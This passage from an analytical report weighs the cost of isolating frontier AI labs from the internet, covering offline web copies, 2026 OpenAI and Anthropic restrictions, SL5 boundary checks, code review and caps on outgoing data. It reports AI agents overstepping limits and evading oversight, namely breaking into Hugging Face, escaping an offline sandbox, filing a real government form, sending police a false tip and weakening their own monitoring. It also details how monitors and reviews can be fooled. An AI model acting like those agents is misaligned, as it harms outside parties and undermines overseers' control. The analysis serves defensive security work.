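| Live web | 80.8 | 29 |

Agents that had only a copy finished 31 percent fewer proofs than agents on the live web, but there are good reasons to think this large gap overstates what an isolated lab would lose. Miao and colleagues warn that the live web can include the published proofs themselves, so the agents may have looked up some of the nine extra proofs. A lab working on an unsolved problem has no answer to look up. The copy was also poor because it gave agents only abstracts, which rarely explain how a proof works. A mirror with the full text of the same papers would presumably do better.

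The benefit of the frozen copy over no web access is also uncertain. With the copy, the agent completed two more of the 51 proofs, which could easily be luck, although its proof score also rose by about five points. The agent's design made a bigger difference. With the same frozen access, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.2 and completed 20 proofs in Miao and colleagues' full system, but scored 59.3 and completed 11 when they simply prompted it for an answer.

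Machine-learning research has no comparison even this good. An older result comes from *MLE-STAR* (2025), a Google system that searches the web for suitable models before writing its own code. Its developers tested it on MLE-bench, a set of past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR earned a medal in 43.9 percent of the contests, while AIDE, an earlier agent, earned one in 25.8 percent with the same model. But MLE-STAR also refines its code differently and combines several solutions into one, so web search may account for most of the gain or hardly any of it.

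Newer work suggests that much of the software around an agent stops mattering once the model is good enough. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several harnesses, the programs that surround a model and organise its work, giving each 24 hours and one graphics processor per contest. A plain coding agent in a single long session won medals in 62.5 percent of 30 MLE-bench contests, compared with 47.1 percent for the best of the more elaborate systems. Both used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that ran on local servers. Letting the model run code and read files itself helped far more than anything else tested.

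These comparisons show that a lab could install the main parts of a strong agent behind an air gap: downloaded weights, an open-source coding program, a processor and the contest data. None of the comparisons switches web access on or off, so they can't show how much the web helps or whether the agent would do as well with no connection at all.

Old contests probably overstate how well an agent does without the web, because the winning methods have been public for years and a model may have learned them in training. Brilliantov and colleagues list this risk among their limitations and say they checked for it. In their runs, the plain agent came up with pseudo-labelling on its own. This is a trick popular on Kaggle in which a model trains on its own predictions for unlabelled data. A model doesn't need to look up a trick it already knows, but it can't already know a method published last week.

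A clean test would give the same model unsolved machine-learning problems, with access to either the live web or a full-text copy of it that is a few weeks old, and measure how long the agents take to get a result. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though any lab with a few spare machines could run one.

### Research that needs only a score

Some research needs almost nothing from outside. In AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions become the starting points for the next round. An isolated lab has everything this loop needs, which is a model, a program, a test and plenty of computing power. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of the code that trains its Gemini models.

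MLEvolve, a more recent relative that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, searches through a tree of candidate programs. With Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, it did better on average than the plain coding agent, though the difference in medals was within the margin of error. With stronger models, the plain agent matched or beat it. A good enough agent seems to run the same sort of loop without a special program to organise it.

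The records of those runs hint at when outside information matters. The plain agent built one general solution early, then spent the rest of the time varying its code and reusing what it had already made. Results improved quickly in the first few hours and levelled off after five to ten hours. If frontier research follows a similar pattern, agents need the web mostly at the start, when they choose an approach, and a copy that is a few weeks old would usually be good enough.

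It's hard to say how much of a lab's research can be scored automatically. Making code run faster can be, and so can getting a lower error from the same amount of computing, but deciding which problem should get the computing can't. Outside reading seems most valuable for coming up with ideas. However, the outside ideas that would help a frontier lab most are probably its rivals' secrets, which a lab with internet access can't find on the web either.

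### Tools that stay outside

Cale wants labs to do their engineering on an air-gapped network, though he admits that working on one is annoying. One objection in the online discussion of his proposal was that better AI tools increase the burden of isolation, because the more developers gain from AI, the more they lose when they can't use it.

AI labs might be an exception, since they can run their own models inside the isolated network, but they would lose other companies' products. An Anthropic employee couldn't use Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, unless the two companies made a deal to install it there. Each additional product would need its own installation and the computing to run it. Cale agreed that productivity would suffer but thought the security was worth it. He wanted labs to start early, while they still have time to fix the annoyances one by one.

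The objection applies to organizations that have no AI tools inside their isolated environment. Suppose the best tools outside make a developer *m* times as productive as working without AI, and the tools inside make the same developer *k* times as productive. Isolation then reduces the developer's output by a fraction 1 − *k*/*m*. With no AI inside, *k* is 1, and the loss rises from 17 percent when *m* is 1.2 to 67 percent when *m* is 3. A bank or ministry with no AI installed is in that position, and its loss grows with every new model. A lab whose internal tools are always nine-tenths as good as the best outside loses 10 percent whether *m* is 1.2 or 3.

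How much an AI lab loses by giving up outside tools therefore depends on how its own tools compare with the best on sale. The lab with the best model loses little by using only that model, and it may have an even better one internally than any on the market. A lab in third place loses more from the same air gap because it has to give up a rival's better model.

The missing products may matter less than a list of them suggests. If a plain coding agent with a strong model does as well as the elaborate systems that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, a lab could probably replace many AI coding products with its own model and some open-source software. But contests don't cover everything developers use, and a lab would still miss products whose value lies in connecting people or in data that the vendor keeps up to date.

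Commercial practice also suggests that a lot of coding doesn't need a live connection. When OpenAI launched Codex, its cloud coding agent, in May 2025, the agent worked with internet access switched off. A set-up script could install packages beforehand, which amounts to a very small mirror. OpenAI soon let customers switch access on but left it off by default, so the agent was probably useful without it. This is only weak evidence about research, because fixing a bug in an existing program needs less from outside than finding a better way to train a model.

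Governments have had to wait to use outside models on isolated networks. In May 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet for US intelligence agencies, about 14 months after OpenAI had released the model to the public. Newer models may well have arrived faster. An AI lab avoids this delay for its own models because it trains them inside, but it would face a similar delay for each outside product that needs a contract, an installation and a security review. At the current pace of progress, a 14-month wait would be a serious setback.

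## How OpenAI and Anthropic restricted internet access in October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had cut some of their own models off from the live internet. Over the preceding months, agents at both companies had reached outside systems without permission. OpenAI responded by training its frontier models offline, and Anthropic by cutting off live internet access in its internal evaluations. These restrictions are the closest thing so far to a real trial of isolation, although researchers at both companies stayed online. Both companies had to work out what a frontier model can do without the web.

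### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI described its arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The arrangement covers models in development, which may not have completed their safety and alignment training, and doesn't affect the products customers use. It mostly affects reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, because earlier stages use stored text. A model that will search the web and operate apps for customers has to practise both during RL, and the live internet is the obvious place to do it.

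Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents still get a browser, tools for operating a computer and somewhere to run code, but all in a closed environment with no access to the live internet. The browser opens pages from an offline copy of the web, which OpenAI calls an "offline world". The system blocks all communication except what OpenAI has authorised between agents.

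OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several barriers around this environment. A sandbox limits what the model can do. A virtual machine, or simulated computer, separates the model's work from the physical machine. Barriers at the edge of the network cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet.

Suppose a training task asks the model to find out when a certain town opened its library. The model searches the index, opens two or three saved pages and gives a year, which a program compares with the right answer. The task doesn't need live pages, and a frozen copy ensures that every attempt uses the same ones. On the live internet, a site might go down between two attempts, and the scores would then partly reflect luck.

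Stored pages aren't enough for tasks in which the agent has to change something. Infocom reports that OpenAI also uses simulated online environments, presumably for this reason.

OpenAI claims that neither training nor "most evaluation" needs the live internet. That is plausible for training, because whoever sets a task usually knows the answer or can check it, and can make sure that the copy contains what the model needs. "Most" implies that some tests do need a connection. One likely example is a test of how an agent copes with unfamiliar websites as they behave today.

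TechCrunch pointed out that it isn't known how well the offline copy works compared with the open web, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*. A model trained only on tidy copies may do badly on a real site with pop-ups, log-in pages and slow connections. If so, the drawback of offline training would appear later, in a product that browses worse than it should.

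The offline copy was in use before the announcement. According to OpenAI's statement on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), a model found a way out of it on 20 September. OpenAI paused frontier training in response and restarted it on 1 October. So the pause was for repairing the offline system and does not include the time OpenAI spent building it.

Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but the company didn't say what those improvements would be. The restriction was still in force on 18 November.

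### What stayed connected

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reduced the number of links through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then set agents to test its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services. In response, the company patched software and tightened the network restrictions.

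TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considered complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. That seems to conflict with the November statement that the whole cluster is cut off. OpenAI may have removed the last connections by November, or the barrier may block the models but let a few of the company's own services through. The second explanation fits better with OpenAI's stated aim, which UNN quotes as being able to prevent "unauthorized, arbitrary" access by models.

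In both cases, software and network settings enforce much of the separation, so a wrong setting can undo it, as happened in September. An air gap avoids this risk because there is no connection to misconfigure.

OpenAI's researchers also stayed connected and kept steering experiments remotely, so they avoided the move to Iowa that Steven Adler warned about. Models that staff use for daily work have more freedom than models in training. Employees can give them access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. For these models, OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

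An agent that plans or codes an experiment for a researcher probably falls into this group. If so, OpenAI cut off web access for the models it was training but kept it for many of its research agents. The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about offline training but very little about how much worse research agents do without the web.

### Why OpenAI didn't simply unplug

OpenAI had tried to restrict connections before, for a different purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reported in July 2025 that to protect its model weights from theft, the company was keeping internal systems offline unless someone approved internet access. Exceptions make such a rule less strict, and AI training seems to need a lot of them.

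The anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose role the company has confirmed, explained this difficulty in the September post on X about OpenAI's thousands of researchers. Almost every post the engineer wrote drew five to ten comments complaining about the sandbox or asking why OpenAI couldn't just disconnect the model. The engineer replied that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that researchers constantly change the environments models train in.

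Cutting network access would break different environments in different ways. One might install software packages whenever it starts, another might check a licence with a vendor's server, and a third might send answers to an outside service for grading. Whoever built an environment is usually best placed to repair it.

New environments would also keep needing things that the offline copy doesn't have. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 researchers each change one environment a week, and that one change in 50 needs something missing from the copy. Somebody at the lab then has to approve, fetch and screen 40 requests a week. If agents take over changing the environments and make ten times as many changes, there are 400 requests a week. Automation would therefore increase the staff time this part of isolation takes, unless agents also handled most of the requests.

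The engineer was defending their own team's work, but OpenAI's experience over the summer supports the account. Right after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the other workloads one by one, moving safety and alignment work first. About a month later, OpenAI still had not moved a significant number of workloads to upgraded environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

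Still, OpenAI took frontier training off the live internet within months of the July incident, which gave the people who asked why it couldn't disconnect its models much of what they wanted. The engineer's account is better evidence that disconnection takes a lot of work than that it is impractical.

### Anthropic's narrower restriction

Anthropic announced its restriction on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's post. Reports differ on what the restriction covers. Infocom describes a limit on the newest models. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* says Anthropic extended an earlier cut-off to all internal evaluations. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays TechCrunch, also says the restriction covers all internal evaluations.

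The restriction probably covered more than the newest models. Some of the incidents behind the decision involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that was about a year old by then, and a limit on only the newest models would have left it connected.

Labs use evaluations to test what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic intends to keep internet access restricted until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation and to monitor them more often.

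| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models in training | No live internet | Not part of the announced restriction |
| Models under evaluation | Live internet unnecessary for most tests, according to OpenAI | No live internet, apparently for all internal tests |
| Models that staff use for work | Wider internet access possible | Move to better-isolated central systems planned |
| Researchers | Online | Online |

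Offline tests can fail in ways that a lab has to watch for. An unreleased Anthropic model once submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or because the model had closed the copy by accident. With no live internet, the same fault would have spoiled the test but left the agency unaffected. Anthropic would still have had to notice the spoiled result and repeat the run.

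A lab that stops running a public evaluation also loses a way to compare its models with rivals' models. This probably doesn't slow research much, since the lab can write private tests to measure its own progress.

### What it cost

The most visible disruption came in September, when OpenAI paused RL training and internal inference of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In August it had announced a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments. A training run affected by both pauses would have lost 25 of the 92 days from July to September, or 27 percent.

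The loss to research as a whole was surely smaller. Researchers can analyse old results while a run is stopped, and the idle chips can do other work. During the September pause, OpenAI had agents powered by its most cyber-capable models look for weaknesses in its defences. But stopping internal inference meant that staff could no longer use the best models as tools. At a lab where agents do much of the work, that could slow research more than a delayed training run.

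How much pauses add to the pace loss, *d*, depends on how often they happen. If a lab stops all its research for 11 days once a year, *d* is about 3 percent. If it does so every quarter, *d* is about 12 percent. These are upper limits for pauses like September's, which stopped only part of the research. OpenAI had two pauses in one quarter, but it was rebuilding its systems at the time, so that rate may not continue.

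Computing costs are easier to estimate. TechCentral.ie reports that the tests of the new defences used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million. OpenAI has since reserved "substantial compute" for continuous testing, which will add to the cost over time.

Monitoring is probably more expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. If, for illustration, the monitored inference were half of a lab's computing, the lab would need 10 percent more computing to do the same research, or would do about 9 percent less research on the chips it had.

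Not all of this is due to isolation, because OpenAI also monitors models with internet access, including every internal deployment that uses tools. A lab with equally capable models connected to the internet would need similar monitoring, and perhaps more, because its agents could do more harm.

In November, OpenAI said that its new requirements also slow its releases and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The requirements include safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed, and stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. A lab with internet access could adopt the same requirements and face the same delays, but isolation accounts for some of the extra work, since OpenAI's safety cases for training now include tests of its containment.

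Engineering has the least public evidence. OpenAI said in August that stricter standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't separate the effects of going offline from those of other security work. The arithmetic on mirrors suggests that storage was probably a minor expense. Building imitation applications and repairing thousands of environments would have taken far more effort.

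Some of the spending also prevents the expense and work of responding to incidents. Outside experts said OpenAI's investigation of the July hack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic had to brief the White House and notify the agencies whose sites its models had used. It did not discover until 28 September that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July, and the department called the delay unacceptable.

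A fair estimate of the cost of offline training would subtract the cost of the incidents it prevents. The most capable models are also the most able to cause an expensive incident, so the net cost of training them offline might be quite small.

### From offline training to an air gap

OpenAI kept frontier training offline for at least seven weeks after the restart, while competing with other labs. If the offline copy had badly damaged training, the company would have had a strong reason to reconnect. This is limited evidence that a frontier lab can tolerate losing internet access. Reconnecting after more than 100 notifications would have been embarrassing whatever the benefit, and seven weeks may be too short for weaknesses in a model's browsing to become obvious.

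An air gap would also require the lab to run its own metrics, logging and authentication inside the gap, along with whatever monitoring and testing now depends on outside connections. This would take more engineering at the start. But OpenAI's testers found most of their opportunities to reach the internet through those connections, so a lab without them might spend less on patching and have fewer pauses. OpenAI may have ended up with an awkward compromise, in which it pays for an offline environment and still has to defend the remaining connections.

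Isolating AI development would also require staff to work behind the air gap, which neither company attempted. The events of October therefore don't help estimate the cost of sealed offices, vetting or ending work from home.

Research agents would lose access to the live web, and OpenAI's claim about training doesn't show how much that would matter. Choosing the necessary pages in advance is harder for an open research problem than for a training task. An agent that has already learned to search and browse offline might work better under this restriction than one used to the live web, but OpenAI has not publicly reported testing this on its research staff's own agents.

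The September pause could still provide a rough upper limit on how much taking agents offline would reduce a lab's research output. For 11 days, OpenAI's staff had to work without internal inference from frontier models. Cutting a research agent off from the web should reduce output less than losing the agent altogether, because staff could always ignore an offline agent that was no use to them. OpenAI could estimate the limit by comparing how much research its teams finished in those 11 days with how much they usually finish in that time, although people may have put off some work until the models came back.

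## Checks at the boundary when agents work faster than people

An air-gapped lab still has to bring in data, move code to the machines that hold the protected models, and get the models' output back to the people and programs that use it. A lab aiming for SL5 would put a check at each of these crossings. Some of the checks need a person, and a team that could keep up with a few hundred human researchers may be unable to keep up with tens of thousands of agents.

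### From the staging area to the enclave

When a research agent needs a new software library, the rules that Thiergart and colleagues drafted for SL5 require the library to wait in the staging area while software screens it for adversarial content. Adversarial content is material built to manipulate an AI model, such as poisoned training examples or hidden instructions. The screening covers everything a model might read, including images, audio and configuration files, and is stricter for riskier material such as training data.

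If the software finds nothing, the library goes through. If it flags something, can't decide or fails to process the file, the library goes into quarantine until a person reviews it. The detailed rules require human review only for quarantined data, although the draft's overview suggests that a person checks everything that comes in. If there is too much quarantined data, the lab may have people review just a sample, as long as it is large enough to show whether the detector works.

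How much work people must do therefore depends on how often the software raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the roughly 10,700 files that PyPI gained each day in 2025, and each took 15 minutes to clear, reviewers would have about 27 hours of work a day. Adding agents wouldn't increase that work, because a lab that mirrors the whole archive screens the same files whether it runs 100 agents or 100,000. Reviewers couldn't check 1 percent of the 479 million new web addresses in Common Crawl's June 2026 snapshot, but the lab could delete every flagged page and would rarely need a page it had deleted.

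Attacks that the software doesn't flag are a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an unsolved research problem. They want labs to invest in better detectors and to record which version screened each piece of data, so that labs can rescan old data when the detector improves. Human reviewers can't make up for a weak detector, since they see only what it flags. An isolated lab would therefore pay for the screening, and wait for it, without knowing whether it stops the attackers who matter most.

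Code bound for a Weight Enclave must pass a stricter check. The lab has to test it to a standard suited to attacks by a state, then sign it cryptographically so that the chips can verify it before running it. This applies even to the small programs that perform individual mathematical operations on the chips. Approving each operation separately isn't enough, because an attacker might combine several harmless ones to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chips could accept operations only in an approved order, or that the lab could merge operations into larger units and verify each unit as a whole. It is still unknown whether either method is practical for training and inference.

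Signing would be awkward for research on making low-level code run faster, because one agent might produce hundreds of versions a day. Agents do this work well because a program can time each version automatically. An agent could test its versions outside the enclave on a model that needs less protection, and submit only the fastest for signing. The lab would then sign a few programs a day instead of hundreds, although the chosen version might run slower on the protected model than it did in the tests.

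The rule that two people must authorise sensitive operations would take more staff time as the number of agents grows. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must hold the top clearance. If agents made 1,000 such requests a day and each approver spent two minutes on each, the approvals would take about 67 hours of staff time a day. A lab could greatly reduce this by approving a whole training plan at once instead of every command in it. Handing the approvals to two agents that run the same model would lose most of the benefit of a second approver, because whatever fooled one would probably fool the other.

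Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. This limit doesn't make anyone wait for approval, but it restricts how much the agents can write out in total.

### A fixed delay in a shorter cycle

In each research cycle, somebody has an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. Suppose that before automation a cycle takes 6 days of human work, 1 day of agent work and 3 days of computing. Isolation makes the human work take 20 percent longer, which adds 1.2 days, and the checks at the boundary add another half day. The cycle grows from 10 days to 11.7.

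The table repeats the calculation for a lab that has automated most of the human work, then for one that has also cut the computing to a day, and finally for one that has automated the checks as well. All the inputs are assumptions, and the times are in days.

| | Human work | Agent work | Computing | Checks | Connected cycle | Isolated cycle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 11.7 | 17% |
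| Automated research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.6 | 15% |
| Faster computing too | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 | 30% |
| Automated checks too | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 2.15 | 7.5% |

Automating the research hardly changes the percentage, but it changes the main source of the delay. Before automation, slower human work accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 extra days. Afterwards, the checks account for 0.5 of the 0.6 extra days. The checks still take half a day, which is 5 percent of a ten-day cycle but 25 percent of a two-day one.

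If *h* is the time spent on human work in a connected cycle, *T* the length of that cycle and *c* the time for checks, isolation lengthens the cycle by a fraction (0.2*h* + *c*) / *T*. Slower human work can add at most 20 percent, because *h* can't be larger than *T*, but the fraction added by checks, *c* / *T*, has no upper limit. If *c* stays at half a day while agents and faster chips keep shortening *T*, the checks eventually take longer than the research.

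In this example, automation can make isolation slow research much more or much less, depending almost entirely on whether the checks speed up along with everything else. The pace loss *d* is a little smaller than the increase in cycle length, because a cycle that takes 30 percent longer means 23 percent fewer cycles a year. The values of *d* for the four rows of the table, from top to bottom, are about 15, 13, 23 and 7 percent.

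The example probably exaggerates the delay for a lab that runs many experiments at once. While one experiment waits for a check, the agents and chips can work on another, so the lab loses the full half day only when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Many cycles wouldn't need a check, because agents may run unreviewed code on confined machines outside the enclave. Computing time might not fall much, since labs often use faster chips to run bigger experiments.

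But half a day is optimistic if the reviewers can't keep up. Suppose they can clear 100 requests a day and agents send 90. Most requests then wait a few hours. If the agents double their output to 180, the backlog grows by 80 requests a day and reaches 2,400 after 30 days, so a new request waits 24 days. The lab then has to find more reviewers or let more requests through without reviewing them properly.

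### What one company did when reviewers fell behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company that faced this choice, although it wasn't isolated. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before they merge it. The company didn't limit developers' spending on AI tools.

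He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could measure how each one's output changed after starting, then subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone at once, including the announcement of the target.

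Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate of the increase due to adopting and using AI is smaller, at 1.46-fold, and is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much. Total volume mattered more for reviewers, since the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as many to review.

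| Share of pull requests | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before, so nearly all the extra human reviewing was approval without explanation. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but a reviewer with a heavier load has an obvious reason to skim.

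Despite this, the company's code didn't get visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers who had just merged AI-written code were no more likely than those who had merged other code to follow it with a bug fix rather than a new feature. He et al. rule out only a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

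An isolated lab should be even more cautious about relying on this result. Developers undo a change when it breaks something, but a backdoor planted by an intelligence service would break nothing until somebody used it. The study gives a lab some reason to relax human review as a defence against ordinary mistakes, but hardly any to relax it as a defence against spies.

The company did not get faster at reviewing, either. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among changes that received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from the first saved code to the merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the rise in volume. The overall delay fell in 2026, mainly because fewer changes went through careful review.

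Agents' code doesn't always wait longer than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average, perhaps because the changes were narrower, though those from four of the five agents also drew more comments. The comparison by He and colleagues is better for estimating the delay because it accounts for the author and the size of the change. A reviewer can still check only a limited amount of code in a day, even if the easy requests go through quickly.

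### When people stop reading the code

Other evidence suggests that the company was not unusual. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations and counted the comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code. By the second quarter of 2026, changes with signs of AI use received comments at 36 percent of the early 2024 rate for all changes, and other changes at 46 percent of that rate. These figures may overstate the loss of attention, because AI tends to write longer code, which may not give reviewers more to comment on.

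About 80 percent of ordinary changes without detected AI use still got a human review. Review was less common for accounts that submit at least 300 changes in a quarter, which probably most closely resemble a lab full of agents. The share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from around 50 percent to under 30, or to about 40 percent when counting only projects that were active throughout. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports even less review of open-source work by people using AI, with 79 percent of merged changes receiving no review or comment from anyone else. The study by Bodkin and colleagues covered prominent organisations, which may have stricter review habits.

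Researchers at the frontier labs describe much the same thing. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people still read the code a model generation or so ago, but that staff now have to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first has produced. At Anthropic, the creator of the coding tool Claude Code described a process in which software reviews the code and people step in only for exceptions.

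If an SL5 regime required people to review all the code entering a lab's enclaves, it would bring back a job that many of the lab's researchers have given up. The slowdown would therefore be larger than an estimate based on traditional software development suggests. Thiergart and colleagues allow code outside the enclave to skip "the full human review process", which implies that code going inside has to pass it, but they don't specify how closely the reviewer must read.

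Models could do the checking instead, as the fourth row of the research-cycle table assumes, which would cut the wait from half a day to a little over an hour. But attackers can write code to mislead a model that reviews it, which Thiergart and colleagues give as one reason for screening incoming data. A lab could use several different models as reviewers, so that an attacker would have to fool all of them. This takes more computing but little more time, because the models can work in parallel.

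Human review gives less protection than its delay suggests if the reviewer only skims. A lab that makes every change wait half a day for approval without comment may be getting a long delay and little protection. It could do better by automating most checks and having people read a few changes closely. Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for research as a whole. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on the work stops until they can. No frontier lab has tried this yet.

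The audits are quick to run because they rely on samples. If a quarter of the lab's work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the lab needs 90 audits for the same chance. Sampling works well for widespread problems like these, but it can't be the main defence against an attack that affects very few files. If one file in 10,000 carries a planted flaw, a lab would have to check about 46,000 files for a 99 percent chance of picking a flawed one, and the reviewer would still have to notice the flaw. A lab can use samples to learn whether its automated checks usually work, but it has to rely on those checks to catch a rare attack.

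### How fast data can leave the enclave

The limit on outgoing data protects the weights if an attacker gets past every other defense. It has to be low enough that copying the weights would take too long to be worth trying. Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit to each lab and list the right value among their open questions. In his security forecast, Dean counts weights as secure if an attacker would need at least two months to steal them, so 60 days is a reasonable starting target for the copying time.

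If the weights take up *W* bytes and copying them must take at least *t* seconds, the cap is *W*/*t*. For 10 terabytes and 60 days, that is 1.9 megabytes a second. The agents' models run inside the enclave, so everything they write for use outside has to pass through the same capped connection. Suppose 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had running at once, each write 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token. Together they would send 6 megabytes a second, and the cap would let through about a third of it. If the lab wants theft to take at least a year, the cap falls to 0.32 megabytes a second, about a twentieth of what the agents write.

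| Agents | Output | Share that fits under a 60-day cap | Share that fits under a one-year cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6 MB a second | 32% | 5.3% |
| 300,000 | 60 MB a second | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The cap depends on the model's size, not the number of agents, so with ten times as many agents, each gets a tenth as much of the connection. The same cap therefore becomes more of a burden every year for a lab that keeps automating more of its research, even if its security stays the same.

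In 60 days, 30,000 agents would write about 31 terabytes, three times the size of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and that a lab otherwise needs other controls. On these assumptions, a lab with as many agents as Anthropic already fails that condition unless it reduces what it sends out.

Smaller models make the problem worse. Dean expected frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink as automated research found more efficient designs. He uses a figure of 2 terabytes for stealing weights. To make copying that much data take 60 days, a lab would have to cap output at 0.39 megabytes a second, or about 6 percent of what the 30,000 agents write. A thief might also accept a slightly worse copy that stores each weight with a quarter as many bits, which would reduce 10 terabytes to 2.5.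 A lab therefore has to set the cap for the smallest copy worth stealing.

Opening a second enclave doesn't help much. It would have its own connection, so the agents could send twice as much, but a thief who had broken into both enclaves could take half the weights from each and finish in half the time.

Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic, though. Agents spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish, so their average output is probably well below 50 tokens a second. Text also compresses well, and if it shrank to a third of its size, the 6 megabytes would become 2, which is almost low enough for the 60-day cap. But a lab can keep adding agents, and it can't compress the same text again to make up for the extra output. The cap doesn't apply to incoming data, so it doesn't limit how much agents can read.

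A lab might accept a looser cap, because data leaving an enclave is still behind the air gap. A thief would have to get the weights out of the enclave and then off the isolated network. The cap doesn't protect algorithmic secrets in any case, since a kilobyte of them could leave the enclave in about half a millisecond.

### Sending less

The simplest way Thiergart and colleagues suggest to stay under the cap is to release the agents' answers without their reasoning. If we assume that reasoning makes up four-fifths of the output, the 30,000 agents would send 1.2 megabytes a second without it. That is below the 60-day cap but nearly four times the one-year cap.

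The agents could still use their reasoning for the next step, but their supervisors would lose a way to find out what went wrong. OpenAI was able to report that the two agents that weakened its monitoring had considered whether to keep the safeguards, presumably because somebody had read their reasoning. A lab could run its monitoring inside the enclave and send out only the alerts, but it would then have to test and sign every update to the monitoring software and release the relevant reasoning whenever an investigator asked for it.

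Summarising results inside the enclave can greatly reduce the amount of data that has to cross the boundary. If a researcher tests a new model on 1,000 questions and each answer runs to 1,000 tokens, the full answers take up about 4 megabytes, while a table of scores takes up a few kilobytes. But researchers often learn most by reading the answers and noticing something they weren't looking for, such as a model that gets the right result by cheating. A program that produces the table won't report this unless someone wrote it to check for cheating. If a model writes the summary, the lab also has to trust that it hasn't left out unfavourable results.

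A lab could also move the systems that read the most output into the enclave, so the data never has to leave. One candidate is the software that grades a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. But researchers change their graders often, and the lab would have to test and sign each new version. Every program added to the enclave also gives an attacker another thing to exploit, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want as little software there as possible.

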